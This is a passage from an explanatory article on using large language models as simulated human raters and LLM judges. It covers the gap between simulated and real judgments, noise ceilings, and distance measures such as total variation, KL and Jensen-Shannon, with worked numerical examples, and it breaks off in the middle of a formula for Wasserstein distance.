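# Using AI models as stand-ins for human raters: measuring and bounding the gap between simulated and real judgments

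## Human raters, simulated raters and the gap between them

A rater is a person who labels, scores, compares or answers something for a study or for training an AI model. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have increasingly given these tasks to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and used their replies in place of people's. A simulated rater, or simulator, is an LLM asked for the answer that a person or a population of people would give. Simulated answers are quick and cheap, but they differ from real ones by an amount that depends on the question, the people and the model. Much of the research on simulated raters tries to measure this gap and determine what one can safely conclude from the data despite it.

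### What raters do

AI developers use raters' judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies and pick the better ones, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the first model so that the second model scores its replies highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) treats RLHF as a way of aggregating many people's judgments, which makes it similar to voting.

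Rating work now involves much more than choosing the better of two answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her job to ChatGPT and took one with Mercor, a company that sells training data. She joined several hundred people who made up questions a chatbot user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. One task took hours. Her next assignment was to score real conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

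People also rate models after training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), see two anonymous models' replies to the same question and vote on them. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

The oldest use of raters is in surveys and experiments, which need not involve AI. Pollsters ask people what they think, and psychologists and economists record what people do in experiments. In this broad sense, a rater can be someone who answers a survey on religion or someone who accepts or refuses a low offer in a bargaining game. Whether a simulator is a good replacement for human raters depends on the use. A developer training a model on comparisons needs the right verdict on all, or at least most, pairs of replies. A pollster needs the right proportions, which a simulator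 can produce even if it is wrong about many individuals, as long as its errors cancel out.

### Why replace them

Expert raters are expensive. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to help train AI models, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that about 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform alone each week.

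Cost is only one reason to simulate human raters. People also read slowly, get tired and work limited hours, while AI systems produce more and more output to check. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and they point out that human judgment enters at every stage of the training meant to make AI systems behave as people want. Social scientists have a slightly different reason, which is that a simulated experiment can help them decide whether to run a costly real one, and in what form.

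### Judging and simulating

A model can stand in for a human rater in two ways. An LLM judge gives its own verdict on an output, usually by applying criteria or a rubric, and someone uses that verdict in place of a human one. A simulator predicts the verdict a person would give. The two verdicts are the same when people get the answer right and agree with each other, but they can differ when people make mistakes or disagree.

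"The old man the boat" is a grammatical sentence in which "man" is the verb and "the old" are the people crewing the boat. Linguists call it a garden path sentence because the obvious reading is wrong and makes the sentence seem ungrammatical. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) compares two prompts for such sentences. One explains what a garden path sentence is and asks the model to classify examples. The other says that Ms. Olson was asked whether a sentence was grammatical, and leaves the model to fill in her answer. A model judging the boat sentence should always answer "grammatical", but a model that gives that answer for every simulated reader is a poor simulator, because many people would misread the sentence and call it ungrammatical.

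The wording of the request also matters on questions with no correct answer. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, to four models. They measured how far each reply was from the answers of real respondents in a given country, on a scale from 0 to 1. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave its own answer, the average gap was 0.343. Asking it to answer as if it came from the country reduced the gap to 0.313, and asking it to predict how someone from the country would answer reduced it to 0.270. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved much less, from 0.312 to 0.293. The remaining gaps look worse than they are, because the researchers compared a single reply with the full range of human answers, which it can't match when people disagree. The improvement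 is easier to interpret, and it was small for the United States (0.025 for GPT-5.4) and Great Britain (0.010).

In practice, the distinction between judge and simulator is often unclear, because a judge's verdict becomes a forecast of human opinion whenever someone treats it as one, regardless of the prompt.

### The first experiments, in 2023

Three works from 2023 set the pattern for much of what came later. Their study designs and criticisms remain more relevant than their accuracy figures, which came from models that are now long out of date.

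Aher and colleagues proposed the Turing Experiment, which tests whether a model can reproduce the behavior of a whole sample of study participants, rather than pass for one person as in Alan Turing's imitation game. The researcher writes a program that fills a prompt with the experimental condition and a participant's details (here a title and a surname, such as Ms. Olson), has the model complete the record, and repeats this with other names. The model should have seen no data from that particular experiment, or it may just repeat the known result, but Aher and colleagues concede that this is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. They tried four classic studies, and the largest model reproduced the known finding in three of them: a bargaining game, a study of garden path sentences and Stanley Milgram's study of obedience.

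The fourth experiment tested the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's rough guesses to average out near the truth, so it needed simulated people who guess badly. It went wrong with the newer models because most simulated participants gave exactly correct values for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminum (660 °C). Aher and colleagues named this the "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that it came from the training that makes models more truthful. If they were right, training that improves a model's judgments can also make it worse at simulating people.

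In the same year, Dubois, Li and colleagues applied simulation to the training of AI models in *AlpacaFarm*. To let researchers without large budgets study learning from human feedback, they replaced crowd workers with LLMs that compared pairs of replies. They reported that an experiment cost $70 and took hours with simulated feedback, compared with $3,150 and days with human feedback.

Dubois and colleagues first simulated human raters with a single prompt to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. It agreed with the human raters a respectable 65% of the time, but training on its answers led to qualitatively different results than training on human feedback. Human feedback is noisy because people differ from each other and the same person is not always consistent. This noise contributes to over-optimization, a well-known failure in which training keeps raising the predicted score after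 the replies have stopped getting better. The answers from a single GPT-4 prompt were too uniform to reproduce this failure. They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, then flipped a quarter of the answers at random. Training with this deliberately noisier simulator also produced over-optimization.

They also ranked training methods twice, once using simulated feedback and evaluation and once using human feedback and evaluation. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when they left out models they had not trained themselves. This is strong evidence that the simulation works for choosing between methods, which was its intended use. It is much weaker evidence that any particular simulated answer was right, because a simulator can misjudge every method by a similar amount and still rank them correctly.

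The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng and colleagues. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of two very similar replies, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases.

Researchers have since begun to train simulators as well as prompt them. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that rate an assistant after each turn of a conversation. Across 909 conversations that real users had rated, the simulators' ratings tracked the users' own more closely than ratings from models that were only prompted. An earlier test in the same paper had no real ratings, so it compared the simulators' ratings with an LLM judge's estimates of users' ratings. Results for surveys have been less favorable. *Can AI Stand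 In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a study from the American polling organization Pew Research Center, found that synthetic respondents estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

### Notation and a running example

Some notation makes it possible to state the gap exactly. Let *x* be an item, meaning one thing to rate or answer, such as a survey question or a pair of AI replies. Let *c* be the context, which is everything the answer is conditioned on: the item itself, the instructions, the rater's profile and any earlier answers. Write *y* for an answer. Then

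P(*y* | *c*) = the probability that a human answer in context *c* is *y*,

Q(*y* | *c*) = the probability that the simulator's answer in context *c* is *y*.

When the context is fixed, we can write just P and Q. Both are distributions because there is usually no single human answer. Dubois and colleagues call the same pair p_human and p_sim. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post about AI systems that rely on human judges, likewise models a person as a function from questions to distributions over answers.

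P and Q are not equally easy to get at. For a question with *k* permitted answers, a researcher who can see the model's probabilities can compute Q without drawing any samples. Aher and colleagues did this by taking the probability *p* that the model continues the prompt with each permitted answer and rescaling so that the results sum to 1:

Q(*yᵢ* | *c*) = *p*(*yᵢ* | *c*) / [*p*(*y₁* | *c*) + … + *p*(*yₖ* | *c*)].

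This gives the proportions that infinitely many runs would produce. There is no equivalent for people, so we can only estimate P by asking some of them, one at a time.

Suppose 40% of people approve of something, while the simulator's figure is 60%. Then P(approve) = 0.4 and Q(approve) = 0.6, and the gap is 20 percentage points. A pollster who relied on the simulator would report a majority that does not exist. Statisticians have many other ways to measure the distance between two distributions, but for a yes-or-no question the simple difference is a good start.

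Comparing the distribution of human judgments, P, with the simulator's, Q, is a better start than the agreement rate, which early work on simulated feedback and LLM judges tended to report. Suppose 40% of people approve and the simulator approves 60% of the time. Two people picked at random agree with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, while a random person and a draw from the simulator agree with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Agreement drops by just four points even though the simulator has turned a minority into a majority. A model that always returns "disapprove" agrees with 60% of people, which beats even a perfect simulator with Q equal to P, although it implies that nobody approves. This makes it much less surprising that GPT-4 reached 65% agreement in AlpacaFarm while failing to reproduce human variety.

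### Two errors

P describes people's answers, which can be wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when they check the work of capable AI models. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of LLMs reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Psychologists have found many similar effects. For example, an irrelevant number can skew an estimate, or people may stop searching at the first option that seems good enough. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) argues that these distortions contaminate the feedback that trains today's AI systems.

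Human error is the distance between human judgment and the truth, and simulation error is the distance between the simulator's answers and human judgment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explicitly distinguishes the two because its argument for the safety of an AI system needs a limit on each.

The running example shows how human error and simulation error combine. If the item that 40% of people approve of is an invalid mathematical argument, nobody should approve of it. Human error is then 40 points, simulation error is 20, and the simulator is 60 points from the truth. If the argument is valid and everybody should approve, human error rises to 60 points and simulation error is still 20, but the simulator is only 40 points from the truth, closer than the human raters. The simulator's distance from the truth is at most the sum of the two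 errors, and it can be much less when the errors are in opposite directions.

Someone who only wants correct answers may be happy with the second case, but for someone who wants to know what people think, it is as large a failure as the first. Research on simulated raters studies simulation error. It takes human judgment, mistakes included, as the target and measures how far Q is from P. On a matter of pure opinion, there may be no further truth to compare with, and then simulation error is the only one of the two errors that exists.

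## Which human judgment the simulator should match

To measure simulation error, a researcher first has to decide which human judgment to compare the simulator with. There are four common targets:

- One person's answer is what a particular rater gives for the item.
- The majority label is the most common answer, the *y* with the highest P(*y* | *c*).
- The population's mean is the average answer, once we code answers as numbers (such as 1 for approve and 0 for disapprove).
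- The whole distribution is P itself, the share of people who give each answer.

The majority label and the mean can be calculated from P, the distribution of human answers, but P can't be recovered from them. A mean of 3 on a five-point scale could come from people who all answer 3, or from people split evenly between 1 and 5. P also depends on whose answers count. Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that a reliable automatic rater must learn the full distribution of preferences in a target population, so someone has to choose the population first. When raters disagree, even a perfect P for the population doesn't show how a particular rater will answer. To predict that, the model needs information about the person in its context.

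### A 55-45 item

Suppose 55% of people approve of a chatbot's reply and 45% disapprove. Which of these three simulators is best depends on the target:

| Simulator | Most common answer matches the majority? | Agreement with a random person | Error in the share approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | Yes | 55% | 45 points |
| Approves 55% of the time | Yes | 50.5% | 0 points |
| Approves 48% of the time | No | 49.8% | 7 points |

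Always giving the majority answer produces the highest agreement but the largest error in the shares, as in the earlier example where 40% approved. The simulator that approves 48% of the time gets the majority wrong but is only 7 points from the true share of 55%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that a model that is very confident in one answer when people are evenly split is poorly calibrated, even if its answer matches the majority vote.

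Many datasets hide this problem because they record only one answer per person and question. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, treat that answer as a single draw from P. They prove that accuracy, which checks whether the simulator's top answer matches the recorded one, can rank a bad simulator above a perfect one. On the 55-45 item, the recorded answer is "disapprove" 45% of the time. When it is, a simulator that always answers "disapprove" scores 1, and the perfect simulator, whose top answer is "approve", scores 0. Over many items, the perfect simulator tends to score higher because its top answer is right more often. But accuracy can't distinguish the perfect simulator from the one that always answers "approve", however many items there are, because both have the same top answer.

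The problem is worse when people are more divided. Wang and colleagues measure this with a normalized subjectivity coefficient, the entropy of P divided by its maximum:

*s* = −Σ P(*y* | *c*) log P(*y* | *c*) / log *k*,

where *k* is the number of permitted answers. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. A 90-10 item scores 0.47 and the 55-45 item scores 0.99.

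To allow simulators to be compared with full distributions, 193 people answered 100 survey questions by dividing a set of balls among the options to show how likely they were to choose each one. The models were trained only on the option with the most balls. After standard fine-tuning on these single answers, the average total variation distance from people's stated distributions was 0.395. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. On a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".) Pooling similar people's answers to the same question, and pooling more widely where opinion seemed more divided, reduced the distance to 0.272. The benefit was mixed on the least divisive third of questions. It is also unclear how well the balls capture P, since they record what people believe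 about their own tendencies, not how they would answer if asked ten times.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, which limits how well any predictor can score. The best possible score is called the noise ceiling. On the 55-45 item, a predictor that knows nothing about individual raters can agree with at most 55% of them on average. Dividing a score by its ceiling gives a normalized score, so the simulator that always approves gets 0.55 / 0.55 = 1. Each ceiling applies to only one target, and this simulator reaches the ceiling for agreement but misses the distribution by 45 points.

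When the target is the population's mean, researchers usually report the correlation between the simulator's scores and the average human rating across items. The average of a few ratings is itself noisy. *SCRIBE* (2026) estimates the ceiling from a measure of reliability called the intraclass correlation. If *R*₁ is the expected correlation between two single raters, then the average of *n* raters has reliability

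*Rₙ* = *n R*₁ / (1 + (*n* − 1) *R*₁),

and a model that knew every item's true value would have a correlation of √*Rₙ* with that average.

Suppose three people rate each item and *R*₁ is 0.25. Then *R*₃ = 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5, and the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71. A simulator with a correlation of 0.60 has a normalized score of 0.60 / 0.71 = 0.85. With twelve raters per item, reliability rises to 0.8 and the ceiling to 0.89, so we would expect the same simulator's raw correlation to rise to about 0.76, even though the simulator is no better. Raw correlations from studies with different numbers of raters are therefore not comparable. *SCRIBE* estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would need about 14 raters per item for its ratings without context, and 25 to 29 for those in context.

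A typical human rater scores well below this ceiling. In the three-rater example, one person's ratings would correlate at only about 0.32 with the average of the other two, so a simulator could easily beat the typical rater and still have room to improve. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report both benchmarks in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. They collected 14,706 ratings of how strongly people associate phrases such as "a defined jawline" with women, men and non-binary people, then put the same questions to 16 LLMs. Human ratings were most reliable for women and least reliable for non-binary people, so a lower raw correlation for non-binary people could partly reflect noisier human data. The models reproduced only part of the human pattern, and their ratings covered a narrower range than people's.

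If the target is one person's answer, the natural benchmark is how often that person gives the same answer when asked again. A simulator that predicts 68% of someone's answers, when the person repeats 80% of them, gets a normalized score of 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. Some simulations built from interviews use this kind of benchmark. But a simulator can exceed it and get a normalized score above 1. Someone who approves of an item with probability 0.9 on any occasion will give the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while a simulator that always predicts approval will be right 90% of the time. A score above 1 therefore doesn't mean that the simulator predicts people's answers better than they could themselves.

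### How disputed items flatter a judge

An LLM judge may not be a safe replacement for human raters even if it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, shows how this comparison can mislead.

One of their tests used Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge on MNLI, a dataset in which five people labeled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. People scored 0.70 with each other and the judge scored 0.72 with the majority label, so the judge looked as good as a person. Then they split the items by how much people agreed. On the 16% with the most disagreement, people scored 0.04 with each other and the judge scored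 0.37 with the majority. On the 58% where all five people agreed, people scored 1.00 and the judge scored 0.83.

The judge's lead on disputed items comes from an uneven comparison. The human score measures how well individuals agree with each other, while the judge's score measures how well the judge agrees with the majority label, which is less noisy than any individual's label. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues found that when most items are disputed, even random labels can seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other. If two people disagree, a random third label matches one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

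The comparison on unanimous items instead favors people, who score 1.00 by construction even though a sixth person would probably dissent on some of those items. The judge's errors are still informative. On 11% of these items it contradicted all five people, which a reader would not expect from the overall scores of 0.70 and 0.72. Elangovan and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement.

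For matters of perception, where disagreement is legitimate, they also propose a measure that doesn't need a single correct label. It puts all items with the same median human rating *r* (or the same most common answer, for unordered options) into a bin B*ᵣ*, pools the human ratings in that bin into one distribution and the judge's ratings into another, and compares the two:

JS_b = Σ*ᵣ* (|B*ᵣ*| / *n*) · JS(P*ᵣ*, Q*ᵣ*).

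Here *n* is the number of items, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average and is 0 when they are identical. Binning makes the measure usable with only three ratings per item, which are too few to estimate a distribution for each item. But errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose people rate one summary 1, 3, 3 and another 3, 3, 5, while the judge's repeated ratings are 3, 3, 5 for the first and 1, 3, 3 for the second. Both summaries have a human median of 3, so they fall in the same bin. The pooled human and judge distributions are identical, so the measure is 0 even though the judge gave each summary the other's minority rating.

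### When several ratings are reasonable

So far, each rater has had one answer in mind. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, consider raters who think more than one answer is reasonable. This is called rating indeterminacy, and it arises when an item lacks context or the criteria are vague. For example, a comment may be toxic from a stranger but harmless from a friend. Most rating tasks force people to choose one option anyway. Researchers can instead ask for a response set, meaning every option that could reasonably apply.

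Forced choice loses information that more forced-choice ratings can't recover. Suppose 55% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable and 45% think only "not toxic" is. Forced choice gives a 55-45 split. It gives the same split if 40% accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic", and 30% accept both and pick one at random. But the share who find "toxic" reasonable is 55% in the first population and 70% in the second. A moderator who wants to remove anything people could reasonably call toxic needs to know that share. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets (the answers each rater finds reasonable) only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit, for instance by adding a "maybe" option.

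This affects which judge to choose because LLMs and people can resolve the same uncertainty differently. Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial LLMs, judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 30% worse on later tasks than judges selected using response sets. In the toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets but ranked seventh of eight under forced choice, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first.

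These figures depend on an assumed probability that someone who chose the negative option also considered the positive one reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues varied this probability to construct human response sets, because the existing datasets contained none. When it was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compared full distributions, did almost as well as response sets. Measures based on a single correct label did worse even at low values. The experiment shows that forced choice can seriously distort the selection of a judge, but not how often it does so with real raters. Finding out may take fairly little data, since 100 items with both kinds of rating recovered most of the benefit of response sets in their tests.

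### Can models predict where people disagree?

A simulator that matches P has to predict both the majority label and how much people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 60 setups on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Asking a model what proportion of people would give a label predicted disagreement better than sampling its answer ten times, but sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

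Where people were most divided, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that those from the reasoning models mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while those from the ordinary models took people's different backgrounds into account. These models date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

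Work from 2026 suggests the difficulty has persisted, at least for the models tested. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared a panel of nine LLM judges with 100 human labels per item. The average total variation distance between the two was 0.192 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.345 on the third where they agreed least. Some of that increase is unavoidable with only nine votes, because the votes of nine random people would also differ from an evenly split three-way distribution by about 0.18 on average. The rest is a failure to reproduce the spread of human answers.

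Larger panels of LLM judges may not solve this. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that between 55% and nearly all of the variance in human ratings, depending on the dataset, could not be recovered from the scores of a group of judges.

Training on individual human ratings helps more. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) measured the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence, with a maximum of about 0.83 on the paper's scale) between a small open model's ratings and people's on 14 benchmarks. The distance averaged 0.565 for the unadjusted model, 0.377 with the best method that adjusted only its output probabilities, 0.352 with a learned correction to its internal activations, and 0.338 with fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning leaves a sizable gap, although some of it is noise from the small number of human ratings per item.

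Other evidence is more encouraging. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) sorted questions about court opinions by whether three human annotators agreed, and found that models chose "unknown" or "hard to say" more often when the annotators were split. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models and human coders have difficulty with the same texts. These results are compatible with the failures above, because it is easier to predict that people will disagree about an item than to predict how they will divide on it. For example, a model that predicts 80% approval when actual approval is 20% gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority opinion wrong.

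### Is disagreement information or noise?

Whether these failures matter depends partly on how we interpret disagreement between raters. One view is that each item has a correct label and disagreement is noise, which more raters or a majority vote should remove. The other is that disagreement is information about how people's opinions differ. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take the second view and criticize preference datasets for collapsing several people's judgments into one label.

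Some disagreement is noise. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 2,351 comparisons of chatbot replies, each with a single human vote. Three LLM judges all contradicted the vote in 15.8% of comparisons, when 3.5% would be expected if their disagreements were independent. With only one vote per comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the judges share a bias or the voter made a choice most people would reject. But when the researchers averaged over many votes to compare whole systems, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of 23 pairs, which suggests that noisy votes explain much of the disagreement.

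Majority voting helps little when opinion is close. If five random people vote on the 55-45 item, "disapprove" wins 41% of the time. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier study that collected 100 labels for each of a selected set of items from two datasets. The new majority label differed from the original one for 25% of the items in one dataset and 32% in the other.

Other disagreements seem to come from raters' different priorities. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people rated 21 pairs of replies chosen because raters disagreed about which was better. They agreed on the overall winner only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed on specific attributes of the replies 92.8% of the time. The sample is small and selected, but it suggests that many of these raters saw the same strengths and weaknesses and weighted them differently. More careful rating wouldn't remove that kind of disagreement.

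One way to tell genuine differences of opinion from carelessness is to check whether an item's content predicts how much raters disagree, since pure carelessness shouldn't depend on content. Ni and colleagues trained small models on thousands of human labels to predict how raters would split on new items. For hate speech, the predicted and actual amounts of disagreement had a correlation of up to 0.55, which suggests that much of that disagreement is systematic. For the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the correlation was at most 0.02, though some LLMs without this training did better, reaching up to 0.23.

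Predictable disagreement can still come from human error, as when people reliably split on whether a proof with a hard-to-spot flaw is valid. A simulator should reproduce that split because its target is human judgment, not the truth. We can check whether it does if the dataset keeps every individual answer, but not if it stores only the majority label, which discards P.

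## Measures of distance between human and simulated answers

Many measures reduce the difference between P and Q to one number, and they can rank the same two simulators in opposite orders. Which measure to use depends on the decision that the simulated answers will inform. Most are easy to work out by hand for the running example (40% approval among people, 60% from the simulator).

### Agreement, kappa and correlation

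Percent agreement is the share of items on which the simulator and a person give the same answer. Some agreement is luck, especially when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if both raters kept their overall proportions but answered independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For example, if one grader fails every answer and another fails 70% of them, they agree 70% of the time, but *p*ₑ is also 0.7, so kappa is 0. Two people who graded GPT-5's open-ended math answers for *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) had the same pair of scores, 70% and 0.00.

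Kappa is not useful for comparing P and Q on a single item. In the running example, the 48% agreement between a person and the simulator equals the chance level, so kappa is 0. A perfect simulator would agree with a person 52% of the time, but this also equals the chance level, so its kappa would be 0 too. Kappa rises above 0 only when the two raters' answers vary together from item to item.

Pearson's correlation also works across items. For human averages *hᵢ* and simulated averages *sᵢ*,

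*r* = Σ(*hᵢ* − *h̄*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*hᵢ* − *h̄*)² · Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²].

Pearson's correlation, *r*, is unaffected by constant bias because it subtracts the means, and by differences in scale because it divides by the spreads. Suppose 20%, 40% and 60% of people approve of three items, and the simulator's figures are 40%, 60% and 80%. Then *r* is 1, even though the simulator is 20 percentage points too high on every item and shows majority approval for the middle item when only a minority of people approve of it.

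*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLM judges for both correlation and agreement with human raters. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 also agreed with individual people, as measured by kappa, about as well as people agreed with each other or better. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, reports the average absolute error alongside the correlation because a judge that is always too strict can still have a high *r*. Simulated experiments have a similar problem with scale. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two large comparisons of simulated and real effect sizes. The correlations were roughly 0.85 and 0.5, but the models overestimated the effects in both.

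A high correlation is still useful for learning which items people like more, but finding the actual level of approval requires comparing the distributions.

### Total variation

Total variation distance, the largest gap between P and Q on any event *A*, equals half the sum of the differences over single answers:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(*A*) − Q(*A*)| = ½ Σ |P(*y*) − Q(*y*)|.

In the running example, the total variation distance (TV) is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20. TV is the smallest share of simulated answers that we would have to change to make the distributions match, so it is always between 0 and 1. The average score on any test (a function that maps answers to numbers between 0 and 1) differs between people and the simulator by at most TV. These properties make it a popular basis for benchmarks, including the score in *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025).

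A small total variation distance doesn't guarantee that the simulator's top answer is the human favorite. Moving a share *t* of answers from the most popular option to the runner-up reduces the lead by 2*t*, so the two favorites are guaranteed to match only if the lead among people is more than twice the distance. In an example from *RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026), people split 53-46-1 between three statements and the simulator split 45-54-1. The distance was only 0.08, but the simulator favored the second statement while people favored the first. In the same paper, fine-tuning a simulator on survey data reduced the distance on 82.5% of questions, but on 45.9% of those the simulator's top answer was still not the human favorite.

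### KL, chi-squared and Jensen-Shannon

The other common measures for unordered answers depend on the density ratio P(*y*)/Q(*y*), which is 0.4/0.6 for "approve" in the running example and 0.6/0.4 for "disapprove". KL divergence is the average log of this ratio over human answers:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*y*) log[P(*y*) / Q(*y*)].

The KL divergence here is 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.081 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If a forecaster's loss is −log of the probability they gave to the observed answer, KL is the average extra loss from forecasting human answers with Q instead of P.

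KL is infinite if the simulator gives probability 0 to an answer that people sometimes give. One survey question in *RADIUS* was about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. Of the 2,125 people who answered, 221 chose one of the two middle options, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did in 1,000 simulated replies. With these proportions, KL is infinite, while total variation is 0.45. An option that is missing from 1,000 replies may still have a small positive probability, so researchers often add a small amount to every count. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) does this to keep KL finite. The resulting KL can depend heavily on the amount added. On the survey question, adding one reply to each simulated count gives a KL of 1.75 nats, and adding a hundredth of a reply gives 2.36.

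KL also depends on direction. Forward KL, KL(P‖Q), is large when the simulator rarely gives answers that are common among people, while backward KL, KL(Q‖P), is large when it often gives answers that are rare among people. On the same survey question, backward KL is only 0.59 nats because nearly all of the simulator's replies went to the most popular human answer. Mehri and colleagues therefore report both directions, treating forward KL as a sign of missing behaviors and backward KL as a sign of invented ones. Both directions happen to give 0.081 in the running example.

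Chi-squared divergence is the average, under Q, of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ Q(*y*) [P(*y*)/Q(*y*) − 1]² = Σ [P(*y*) − Q(*y*)]² / Q(*y*).

In the running example, the chi-squared distance is 0.04/0.6 + 0.04/0.4, or about 0.167. Dividing by Q makes it very sensitive to answers the simulator gives too rarely. It is also asymmetric, and Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, warn that authors disagree about the order of its arguments.

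Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both infinities and asymmetry by comparing P and Q with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

It is about 0.020 nats in the running example and cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. But it no longer distinguishes missing answers from invented ones.

These differences can change which simulator looks better. Suppose 45% of people approve of something, 45% disapprove and 10% are unsure. Simulator A gives 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% for the same three answers, and simulator B gives 35%, 35% and 30%.

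| Measure | Simulator A | Simulator B | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.09 | 0.20 | A |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.022 | 0.032 | A |
| Backward KL, KL(Q‖P) | 0.071 | 0.154 | A |
| Forward KL, KL(P‖Q) | 0.144 | 0.116 | B |
| Chi-squared | 0.82 | 0.19 | B |

A pollster who reports the three shares should prefer A. A researcher who wants to study unsure people might prefer B, because A would produce only one unsure reply in every 100. Distance measures also disagree in real evaluations. For Llama 3, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.276 between KL and a measure based on squared differences.

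### Ordered scales

None of these distribution measures accounts for the order of the answers. Total variation is 0.20 whether a simulator moves 20% of people from "strongly agree" to "agree" or to "strongly disagree".

Wasserstein distance (also called earth mover's distance) multiplies the share of answers that have to move by how far they move. On a scale from 1 to *k* with equal steps, it is

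W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(*j*) − F_Q(*j*)|, summed over *j* from 1 to *k* − 1,

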